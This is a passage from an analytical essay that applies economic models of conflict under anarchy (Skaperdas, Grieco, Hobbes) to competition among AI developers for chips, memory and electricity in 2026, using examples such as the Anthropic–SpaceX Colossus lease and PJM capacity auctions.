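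Hirshleifer describes anarchy as a spontaneous order rather than chaos, but a fragile one that lasts only under two conditions. Extra fighting must bring strongly diminishing returns, so that a slightly stronger side does not take nearly everything. Contestants' incomes must also stay above the minimum they need to remain viable, unlike those of the desert travellers, neither of whom could live on half a flask. If either condition fails, the order may become formless or give way to a hierarchy.

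Skaperdas calculates how much two countries spend on arms when both want a resource and ownership of it is insecure. They divide it peacefully, in proportion to their arms. This is Tullock's formula again, so if the resource is worth 100, each country spends 25 on arms. Together they spend half its value on settling how to divide it.

Fighting would leave both countries worse off. If a war destroyed a fifth of the resource, each side would buy only 20 in arms, but could expect to end up with 20 instead of 25. In this version of the model, the countries arm more heavily in peace than in war and still prefer peace. Skaperdas points out that the rule they use to divide the resource affects how much they arm. If custom or international law gives less weight to threats, each country gains less from arms and buys fewer of them.

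The side that is better at producing things may be weaker. In Skaperdas's model, each country can make guns or butter, which stands for everything useful. A country that makes butter efficiently gives up more of it for each gun, so it makes fewer guns. In the simplest version, a country four times as productive as its rival makes half as many guns and gets only a third of all the butter. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, because the result need not hold under more realistic assumptions, and some productive countries are also powerful. Skaperdas (1992) had already shown in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* that conflict is not inevitable without property rights, although one side may dominate the other when they cooperate.

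Rivals may fight even when settling would waste less. Misjudgement is one reason. Another, which Skaperdas thinks economists underrate, is that a victory can be permanent. In his example, two states divide 100 units in each of two periods, and each has to spend 20 on arms in each period. If they settle, each keeps 30 per period. A war in the first period would destroy 20 units and give each side an even chance of winning the other 80, so after arming, each could expect to keep only 20 from that period.

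But the war eliminates the loser. In the second period the winner takes all 100 and no longer needs arms, so an even chance of winning is worth 50, compared with 30 from settling again. Both states do better by fighting if they give the second period more than half the weight of the first. In this example, caring about the future makes rivals fight, rather than cooperate as people often assume, because neither can promise to stop arming and the winner's advantage lasts.

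Insecurity can also cancel the gains from trade. Skaperdas describes models in which countries do better without trade if it raises their security costs by more than it brings in. This can happen when foreigners will pay more than domestic buyers for disputed oil or diamonds, which makes those resources more worth fighting over. In the example of the 30 idle units, the owner gained 120 from the lease, so it would do better to leave the units idle if it had to spend 130 protecting its data centre from the tenant.

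Spending on a contest can also provoke more spending. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. A state that arms to deter an attack gains less from peace, because it has to pay for the arms even in peacetime, and this gives the other side more to worry about. A court that both sides trust would spare them most of this expense, which is a modern version of Hobbes's case for a sovereign.

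### When a party minds what its rival gains

In Skaperdas's model a country's share depends on how many arms it has compared with its rival, so a deal that makes both richer can leave one of them weaker. The political scientist Joseph Grieco built a theory of cooperation on this worry in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argues that states care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with what a partner gains from the same deal. One can write his idea as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, k is a number above zero that measures how much the state minds the gap, and U is how good the deal looks to the state once it has considered the gap.

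Suppose a seller would gain 60 from a deal and the buyer would gain 100. The gap is 40, so the deal's value to the seller, U, is 60 − 40k, where k is how much the seller minds gaining less than the buyer. U is nearly 60 when k is close to 0, 20 when k is 1, and 0 when k is 1.5. If k is above 1.5, the seller refuses, although the deal would have made it 60 better off.

The higher k is, the more the dealing looks like a zero-sum contest. If both parties cared only about the gap, one would see a loss of 40 and the other a gain of 40.

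The seller might still agree if it could change the price. If the buyer pays 20 more, each side gains 80 and the gap disappears, so the seller will accept whatever the value of k. Concern about relative gains can therefore change the terms of a deal without preventing it. Changing the price works less well when the buyer gains military strength, because it may be hard to say what payment would make up for that.

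In *Neo-institutional realism*, Robert Lieshout (1992) points out that Grieco's formula does not match Grieco's own claim that a state will stay out of an arrangement if its partners are likely to gain relatively more. If a state expects to gain 25 and its partner 60, Grieco's claim means it should refuse. But with a k of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × (60 − 25) = 0.5, so the state accepts. Unless k is fairly large, the formula allows many of the unequal deals that Grieco expected states to reject.

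Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens if there is no deal. A state may dislike an alliance that benefits its ally far more than itself and still join, because otherwise a common enemy will destroy it. Similarly, the seller's limit of 1.5 for k holds only if the buyer gains nothing when the seller refuses. If the buyer could gain 80 from another supplier, refusing would leave the seller with no gain and a gap of 80, which is worse than the original deal whatever the value of k. If the buyer could gain only 20 elsewhere, the seller would refuse once k passed 3. Relative gains therefore count against a sale mainly when the buyer has no good substitute.

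A CORDIS research summary, *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, reports Duncan Snidal's conclusion that two states can cooperate more easily than Grieco's side of the debate suggests when there are other states outside the deal. Both partners then gain on the outsiders, which makes up for some of the gap between them. In a later exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco answers that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument instead of confronting it. Snidal's point is probably strongest where several parties are about equally strong. If two are far ahead of everyone else, gaining on the rest does little to reassure the one that gains less.

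## Applying the test to compute

Cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how much they would spend on more. The usual measure is capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The market research firm TrendForce first forecast that eight companies would spend more than $520 billion in 2026, in *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025). By May 2026 the firm was also counting ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and it raised the total to $830 billion in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). In October it raised the total for the same nine companies to $957 billion, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Its forecast for 2027 has risen from about $1.3 trillion,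 the figure DRAMeXchange reported, to more than $1.5 trillion.

Wall Street analysts' forecasts were no better. Analysts usually raise their first estimate of a year's spending by about a third. For 2027, they have raised it by an average of 183% across five American companies, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint. Their estimate for Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

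S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that capital spending will exceed cash from operations at the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027. They cover the difference partly with debt and leases. Saxena's *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (2026) reports one analyst's estimate that four of them will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they generate. That spending total looks low beside TrendForce's, so the gap may turn out to be larger.

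Much of the extra money pays for higher prices. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to grow by only 32% in 2026, while spending more than doubles. In August it estimated in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory chips alone would take 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Some suppliers also want payment in advance, which makes buyers spend sooner without getting more. Higher memory prices largely transfer money to the factories' owners, so the spending totals exaggerate how much compute the companies are adding.

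### Whether the buyers want the same thing

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all design AI chips. A developer short of one kind can often use another, though a buyer of Google's chips and a buyer of Nvidia's may seem to want different goods. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

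They end up wanting the same things from the suppliers behind those chips. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed it data. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough to work at full speed. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced logic and controls nearly all of the packaging, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of both the packaging and the HBM in 2025.

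Ordinary server memory (DRAM) is even easier to redirect from one buyer to another. Late in 2026 some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases for 2027, and North American companies immediately took up the supply this freed, according to 聯合新聞網's *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*, a Taiwanese news report on TrendForce's research. At this level the answer is plainly yes.

### Whether both can have it

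Owners can rent out compute in blocks, so the difficulty is how much there is and how quickly companies can make more. Both differ at each stage of production.

Logic is in short supply, but it is not the tightest limit. Logic factories are slow to build. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and in October 2026 it added another factory in Tainan for its 3-nanometre chips. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's investor call, TSMC expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. But the four AI chip designers used only about 12% of the most advanced logic in 2025, so they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops for capacity at existing factories.

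Packaging was the main obstacle in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity quickly. techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. The expansion did not shorten the wait for AI chips, because buyers then ran short of HBM.

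Memory is the tightest limit now. TrendForce expects existing factories to switch to newer processes and new ones to start up in the second half of 2027, which should raise the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM by 27% that year.

The last stage is the data centre itself, often called the shell. A large one usually takes years to build, though Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, notes that Colossus 1 took 122 days. The Indian Express reported that xAI saved time by running the site on mobile gas turbines and batteries. Waiting for electricity often delays other builders.

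The supply of memory has barely responded to higher prices so far. Contract prices for server DRAM rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise by about another 270% in 2026, to about six times their mid-2025 level. In the third quarter of 2026, the revenue of the world's DRAM makers was 369% higher than a year earlier, but they shipped only about 4% more, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about four and a half times as high, which implies a supply elasticity of roughly 0.01 over that year. The true elasticity is probably a little higher, because the average price also rises when makers switch to more expensive products such as HBM.

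DRAM makers may be prolonging the shortage. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in October that they were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading companies to fall by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. But TrendForce reported in December that shipments were still growing as the makers expanded. If Han's sources are right, the makers are choosing to cause part of the shortage, and buyers cannot end it just by bidding more.

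Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, gives some idea of how such a shortage ends. TrendForce expected the price of flash drives for data centres to rise by 235% in 2026. By November it was forecasting a surplus and falling prices for 2027, because makers had expanded while Chinese cloud companies and makers of consumer devices were ordering less. The DRAM shortage will probably take longer to end. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise more slowly each quarter in the first half of 2027 and to level off in the second.

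### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX in May 2026 shows two competitors dividing scarce compute. Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, so it was rationing access and counting work during busy hours more heavily against subscribers' limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it had planned for tenfold growth but that first-quarter revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

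Anthropic had already signed much larger contracts. Amazon had agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026, and Google and the chip company Broadcom another 5 gigawatts from 2027. Anthropic had also agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud and planned to build $50 billion of data centres with Fluidstack. Most of this would arrive too late, whereas SpaceX could offer more than 300 megawatts within a month.

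SpaceX was struggling to use the site. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a June Bloomberg report that the company had met delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that the network equipment was ageing. The chips were also a mixture, with roughly 150,000 of Nvidia's H100s, 50,000 of the later H200s and 20,000 of the still newer GB200s, according to a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank.

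Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that mixing different kinds of chips slows training, because all the chips have to finish one step before any can start the next. The fastest spend much of their time waiting for the slowest. xAI reportedly got only 11% of the site's theoretical computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. Inference doesn't have this problem, because different chips can answer different users' questions without waiting for each other. Anthropic wanted the site mainly for inference, so the mixture mattered much less to it.

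SpaceX also needed the money. It was about to sell shares to the public, and its AI business had made an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The Indian Express suggested that xAI had more capacity than it needed because its Grok model was attracting few users.

Two weeks after the announcement, it became public that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). The price covers more than Colossus 1, though people often attach it to that site alone. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's final prospectus listed about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, where xAI was training its next model, so Anthropic was by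 then renting part of its competitor's main training site.

At that price, each GPU costs Anthropic about $5.30 an hour. Mirae Asset's analysts, using typical hourly rates, had estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year, or about $2.60 to $3.10 an hour per GPU. Some of the difference must reflect the newer chips in Colossus 2, but the rest is probably the price of getting capacity immediately. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 an hour each, and Alderson suspects that these are newer chips too. SpaceX's finance chief said in October that new capacity was paying for itself in less than a year, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

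That title comes from something Musk wrote in February, just after Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round. He accused its AI of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men. In May he said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed, and that nobody "set off my evil detector". These remarks complicate the earlier use of the lease as evidence against Abizadeh's view that people fight mainly over opinions. Musk presented his approval of Anthropic's values as a condition of the deal, although his company's finances would have been reason enough to make it.

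Musk's condition that Anthropic's AI must not harm humanity appeared in a post on X but not in the press release (Fortune, 2026), and nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract (Euronews, 2026). The ordinary notice clause probably matters more. Under the June terms, either company could give 90 days' notice to end the deal after the first three months, which explains why Musk called it a 180-day lease while SpaceX's prospectus described payments until 2029. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

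The companies have since enlarged the deal. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. After those dates SpaceX could end Anthropic's access within 90 days without having to prove any harm to humanity.

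Doing so would be expensive. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. The AI business made an operating profit of $431 million that quarter and invested $16.44 billion, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. SpaceX had also bought the programming company Cursor, so not all of the improvement comes from renting out chips. Still, Anthropic's rent is helping a competitor build more compute.

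### Whether a developer can survive without more

A frontier developer cannot exist without compute, but the companies are bidding for additional compute, and several have managed without it. Anthropic ran short in the spring and irritated its customers, yet its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. It listed on the stock market in November and raised about $81.3 billion. xAI gave up a data centre and continued training Grok at another. Phone and laptop makers plan to put less storage in each device because memory has become more expensive.

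All of these are large companies or have rich backers. A small developer that has no long-term contract and can't pay in advance is more likely to fail, and its failure might attract little notice. Even so, it would be in the same position as any business that can't afford its materials, and it could use smaller models, rent less compute or sell itself.

Buying too much compute may also be dangerous. Anthropic reported about $900.9 billion in future commitments in November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If its sales stopped growing, those commitments could threaten the company more than a shortage of compute would, although it can cancel some of them. "Vital" therefore describes the extra chips poorly, because ordering too much of something a party needs to live does not usually put that party at risk.

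### Whether a common power protects the buyers

SpaceX and Anthropic are both American companies, and a court can hold either to its contract. But the contract doesn't guarantee that Anthropic will keep the chips beyond the notice period. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers for the capacity if the agreements ended, because frontier compute was so scarce. It could presumably have demanded more money by threatening to end them. According to the public record, the two companies agreed to a larger deal with a longer period in which neither can leave.

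The memory market offers a harder test, since Korean companies supply American buyers and would profit from breaking their promises. Some long-term agreements signed since the spring of 2026 set a maximum price. By the last quarter of the year, these caps covered nearly half of the volume purchased, and TrendForce cites them as one reason it expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by only 10% to 15% that quarter. The sellers seem to be keeping agreements that cost them money. They may be doing so because courts could enforce the agreements, though a supplier that expects to sell to the same few customers for decades also has a reputation to protect.

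States have no such court above them. Alderson mentions that Iranian drones have hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Those strikes were part of a war fought for other reasons, but they show that owners have to fear attack where no common power can protect a site. Governments can also stop a sale that both companies want, as the United States does with export licences for chips.

### Outbidding a rival or shutting it out

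A company that buys chips to use them also keeps them from everyone else, so the purchase alone is weak evidence of its motive. The clearest way to shut a rival out is exclusive supply, in which a supplier promises not to sell to the buyer's competitors. Anthropic took all the capacity of Colossus 1, but this was not exclusive supply in that sense, since SpaceX remained free to rent other chips to Google and did.

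Long-term reservations are harder to judge. A supplier that knows it will have customers can borrow to build a factory, and the buyer can plan its data centres. But if one buyer reserves most of the output for years, a later competitor may find nothing to buy. It helps to compare the reservation with the buyer's building plans and to check whether the buyer resells what it can't use.

American law has a test for predatory bidding, the extreme case in which a company overpays for its materials to ruin a competitor. Ross-Simmons, which ran a hardwood sawmill in Washington State, accused its much larger competitor Weyerhaeuser of bidding up the price of alder logs to drive it out of business. Weyerhaeuser bought about 65% of the region's alder logs. A jury agreed with Ross-Simmons, and the damages came to about $79 million after the tripling that antitrust law requires. In 2007 the Supreme Court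 unanimously overturned the judgment in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons*.

The Court required a plaintiff to prove that the high bids raised the bidder's costs above what it earned from selling its own products. The plaintiff also had to prove a dangerous probability that the bidder would later recover its losses by using its power as a buyer to push the price of the material below the competitive level. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion listed innocent reasons for bidding high, such as meeting greater demand, trying to win customers, guarding against a future shortage or making a mistake. All of these are common in the market for compute.

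The test does not detect every way of hurting a competitor. In the 1980s the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a strategy of raising rivals' costs, which can be profitable from the start. Suppose a large and a small company each need 100 units of memory, and a contract fixes the price of 80 of the large company's units. The large company then orders extra memory it does not need, which raises the market price by 10 per unit. It pays 200 more for its other 20 units, plus the cost of the extra order. The small company pays 1,000 more and may have to raise its own prices, which would send customers to the large one.

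The American cloud companies' behavior in the third quarter of 2026 looks a little like this. After they finished negotiating multi-year memory agreements, they ordered more server memory. According to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose that quarter. DRAM makers' revenue grew 24.5% from the previous quarter, to more than $192.6 billion.

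The purchases would almost certainly pass the Supreme Court's test. The cloud companies are spending more than they earn, but they are paying now for servers that should bring in money for years, which is different from selling at a loss. They also have little prospect of forcing memory prices down afterwards, because the sellers had more bargaining power in 2026. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron took about 87% of DRAM revenue in that quarter, and several very large buyers compete for their chips.

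Raising rivals' costs is harder to rule out as a motive, because the price limits protect the cloud companies from part of the price increase their own orders cause, while makers of phones and laptops are already close to the most they can pay. But the cloud companies have an obvious use for the memory, and their orders raise one another's costs too. A company would probably not borrow heavily to fill warehouses just to hurt a competitor that could do the same to it. Memory sitting unused beside working data centres with spare power, or orders far larger than a company's planned servers could hold, would be evidence of a motive other than using the memory.

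Alderson raises a similar suspicion about the Colossus 1 lease. Musk was in a legal battle with OpenAI, and he may have rented chips to Anthropic partly to put pressure on OpenAI. Hobbes would call that envy. But the technical problems and the rent explain the deal well enough without that motive, and SpaceX later rented chips to Google too.

### One year and five years

Over the next year the contest is close to zero-sum in physical terms. Suppliers can add only modest amounts of memory before late 2027, so most of what one company secures is memory that another goes without. But the companies are not enemies in Hobbes's sense, because they can divide the supply, most of them can wait, and they compete through bids and contracts that courts will enforce. Small developers and makers of cheap electronics have the most to fear, because they pay the higher prices and have little power to reserve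 supplies.

Over five years the contest is probably positive-sum. The same high prices are paying for factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that will supply the losing bidders as well as the winners. The turn in the flash memory market shows how quickly a shortage can become a surplus when new supply meets weaker demand. The main reason for doubt is that developers' demand for compute may grow as fast as supply, since the scaling laws give them reason to keep using more. Shortages would then keep moving from one component to the next, as they have since 2024, but there would be more compute to divide each year.

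The five-year verdict would change if long-term contracts committed most of the new factories' output to a few buyers and barred the chipmakers from serving anyone else. It would also change if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 of its next factories.

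## Applying the test to electricity

A developer that buys scarce chips mostly deprives other companies that wanted them, but one that secures electricity may harm households and factories on the same grid that never bid against it. They may pay more or face a greater risk of power cuts, and few of them can wait for supply to improve the way a company can wait for chips.

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA put their consumption at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. In April 2026 it projected 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand. By November it had raised its projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the growth.

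Data centres cluster, and in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, their planned capacity far exceeds the peak demand that the local grid can support. The IEA does not expect companies to build all of this capacity.

### Energy over a year and capacity at the peak

A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount of electricity people use over a period. Capacity is the most that power stations can supply at one moment. Suppose a grid has 100 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, and demand averages 60 GW but reaches 100 GW on a few hot afternoons. At full output, the power stations could produce 876 TWh a year, while customers use about 526 TWh. A data centre that draws 5 GW all year needs about 44 TWh, an eighth of the unused 350 TWh.

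Hobbes's remark in *De Cive* about people who want the same thing "at the same time" fits electricity better than it fits chips, because the conflict over electricity may last only a few hours a year. On the hottest afternoon, the data centre needs 5 GW that others are already using, but at four in the morning in April it runs on power stations that would otherwise stand idle.

When electricity runs short during a heatwave, a power cut can kill people who depend on air conditioning or medical equipment, while a developer that goes without power loses some computing time. Because the developer doesn't need the electricity to survive, Hobbes would blame it if it refused to give way to people who do.

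### Waiting for a connection

The developer of a new data centre usually starts by asking the local utility for a connection. The utility checks whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load at peak demand, and may have to build more first. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide. They include wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so some new supply is waiting alongside new demand.

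Developers also have a reason to ask for more than they need. The IEA notes that they often oversize their connections at first and add servers gradually. Hobbes thought it fair for the first possessor to keep a thing that people could not share, and a queue follows much the same rule. The rule works badly when a claim costs little, because each developer protects itself by claiming early and asking for a lot, and everyone behind it waits longer. Excess claims also leave utilities unsure how much to build.

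### What a year of capacity costs

Many grids also have a capacity market, in which the operator pays the owners of power stations to be available when demand peaks, whether or not they run. PJM, the largest US grid operator, holds capacity auctions for a region of more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. The auction price is in dollars per megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) per day. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the recent prices.

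| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 |

A temporary cap set the last three prices. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the latest price was $554.72 and the auction cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion, according to Phillips in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*.

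A household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would have paid about $2.60 a month for its share of capacity at the 2024/25 price and about $25 a month a year later. Actual increases in New Jersey were similar. The Energy News Beat reports in *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* that in June 2025 the state's utility board called PJM's capacity prices the main cause of increases of $22.67 to $28.02 a month.

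The same price would matter little to a data centre. At $325 a day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year. If each GPU draws about 2 kilowatts, a megawatt runs about 500 of them, so capacity costs roughly $240 per GPU per year. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $5.30 an hour for each GPU, or more than $46,000 a year. Capacity therefore costs about half of one per cent of what a GPU can earn, and a price high enough to make data centres use less would be ruinous for many other customers.

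Higher prices have brought in little new supply. PJM (2026) announced in July that its latest auction had secured only 525 megawatts of new generation and upgrades, and had left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. PJM aims for no more than one shortage event in ten years. It says that missing this target means running with smaller reserves and more risk, but does not mean it will fail to meet demand.

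The State of New Jersey says that investors are holding back because they cannot tell how fast data centres will grow, and because PJM is considering major changes to the market. Hobbes thought that industry fails where its fruit is uncertain, and the uncertainty he had in mind came from robbery. The owner of a power station in Pennsylvania worries about having too few customers, or about the authority in charge changing the rules, rather than about seizure. The cap probably adds to the problem, since it limits what a new plant can earn.

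### Who pays

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, tries to isolate the effect of data centres. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion, or 38%. Over the last four auctions the figure was $29.4 billion, or 46%. "This is not something the data centers are actually paying themselves," he told Industrial Info Resources.

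Everyone in the auction pays the same price. PJM bought 138,318 megawatts, so each extra dollar on the daily price per megawatt adds about $50 million a year to the total. A data centre that pushes up the price pays the increase only on its own few megawatts. Much of the money goes to the owners of power stations that already exist, and some of it pays for customers that may never arrive. Utility Dive reported that $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction came from data centres that had not yet been built.

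These totals overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own power stations or have bought capacity on separate contracts. Bowring also takes a side in the argument, since his firm wants PJM to take forecast data centres out of the auction and make them bring their own generation. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reports a smaller effect. In the first half of 2026, counting data centres in the capacity market raised the cost of wholesale power by about 11%, from $103.40 to $114.50 per megawatt-hour. That figure leaves out any effect on transmission and energy prices, and higher energy prices caused more than half of the 50% rise in wholesale costs from a year earlier.

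The losers have a common power to appeal to. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees PJM, which wants to hold a special auction for the missing 6,831 megawatts, with contracts of up to 15 years. Under the original plan, all customers in an area would have shared the cost. In September FERC accepted the plan but suspended it for five months, saying the division of costs "may be unjust and unreasonable", as The Energy News Beat reports. The Department of Energy told FERC that large users, rather than American households, must pay for the generation their projects need. In October PJM proposed a new version that divides the cost according to the growth in large loads.

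Meanwhile, the next regular auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026, and the monitor warns that data centres could add $5 billion to $10 billion to its cost. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that consumer advocates from five states have asked FERC to postpone it. PJM's board refused to delay it, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap already protects customers.

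The dispute over who should pay is bitter, but the parties are fighting it with legal filings, and each side expects to abide by FERC's decision. By Hobbes's standard that is a long way from war. Still, a household in Maryland, where the state's ratepayer advocate says there are hardly any of the data centres, may feel that someone has taken its money without asking.

### Whether new load raises bills or lowers them

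There is good evidence that new demand can make electricity cheaper. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025) examined why prices had moved differently from state to state. A summary by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group reports that, over five years, prices generally fell by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest, and often rose where demand shrank.

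Much of a utility's cost does not depend on how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of fixed cost. A new data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year. If the existing lines and power stations can serve it, the utility spreads the same $1 billion over 12 TWh, and the fixed cost falls to about 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year on new lines and power stations and shares that cost among all its customers, the figure rises to about 11.7 cents. It would stay at 10 cents if the extra spending were $200 million a year. If the data centre paid the whole $400 million itself, nobody else would pay more than before.

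The Berkeley result and the PJM figures are consistent. Cost increases in the study's five years were mostly for maintenance, so growing demand could spread those costs over more sales while requiring relatively little construction. PJM has now run out of spare capacity and has to build more. The study also gives state averages, and commercial customers gained the most from the price reductions, so it is weaker evidence about households.

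The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* found no consistent connection between data centres and higher prices, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. This is consistent with new load lowering bills in some places and raising them in others, including PJM.

### Dividing the grid by time

If the conflict lasts only a few hours a year, a data centre could avoid it by switching off during those hours. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study published in February 2025 by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, calculated how much new load the existing US grid could take if that load switched off when needed. The study covered 22 regions that serve 95% of the country's demand, and set the limit for each at the total demand planners had prepared to serve.

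The answer depends on how much the new load cuts its annual electricity use. A 0.25% cut is the same as switching off completely for about 22 hours a year, or running at half power for about 44.

| Share of annual electricity given up | Equivalent hours fully off | New load the grid could take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

Even the lowest figure is about 10% of the country's peak demand, according to Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study*. It also exceeds the roughly 50 GW that the IEA expects 93 of the world's largest AI sites to draw when complete. In PJM alone, the study found room for 18 GW at 0.5%, according to S&P Global, well over twice the shortfall in the latest auction. Demand has grown since the study, so some of that room has probably been used.

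Switching off costs the developer little compared with waiting for a connection. At $5.30 an hour, the developer loses about $117 of rent on a GPU that stops for 22 hours and about $470 on one that stops for 88 hours. Waiting an extra year for a connection would lose it more than $46,000 per GPU. A developer is therefore far better off agreeing to switch off if that lets it connect a year earlier, and other customers avoid paying for power stations that would run for only a few days a year. Both sides gain, as in the example of the 30 idle units, although here they share hours.

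This is close to Hobbes's rule that people who cannot divide a thing should take turns with it. The grid's capacity on a peak afternoon is still fixed, so competition for it is zero-sum. But the developer mostly wants computing over the whole year, and it can have about 99% of that or more without adding to peak demand, so an agreement covering the year can benefit both sides.

A developer can do this by pausing training, sending users' questions to a data centre elsewhere, or running on its own batteries or generators. AI sites already need batteries because their power use can swing by more than half within a second, and the IEA expects them to have 20 to 25 GW of storage by 2030. But heatwaves can last for days and cover several states, so a battery that lasts a few hours may not be enough, and the sites that could take over the work may be short of power too.

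Spare capacity also runs out. Increasing the load by two thirds, from 76 GW to 126 GW, requires each data centre to give up four times as much electricity. Developers who agree to these cuts early will therefore face larger ones as others join, unless somebody builds more capacity. A region with enough power stations may still lack the lines to carry power to a particular site.

A promise to switch off is also of little use if the developer can break it when its customers are busiest. The grid operator needs to be able to cut the supply itself or charge a penalty much larger than the developer would earn by carrying on. PJM is working on such a scheme, "Connect and Manage", which would let large users connect early if they agree to run flexibly when the grid is short of capacity.

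### Building a private power station

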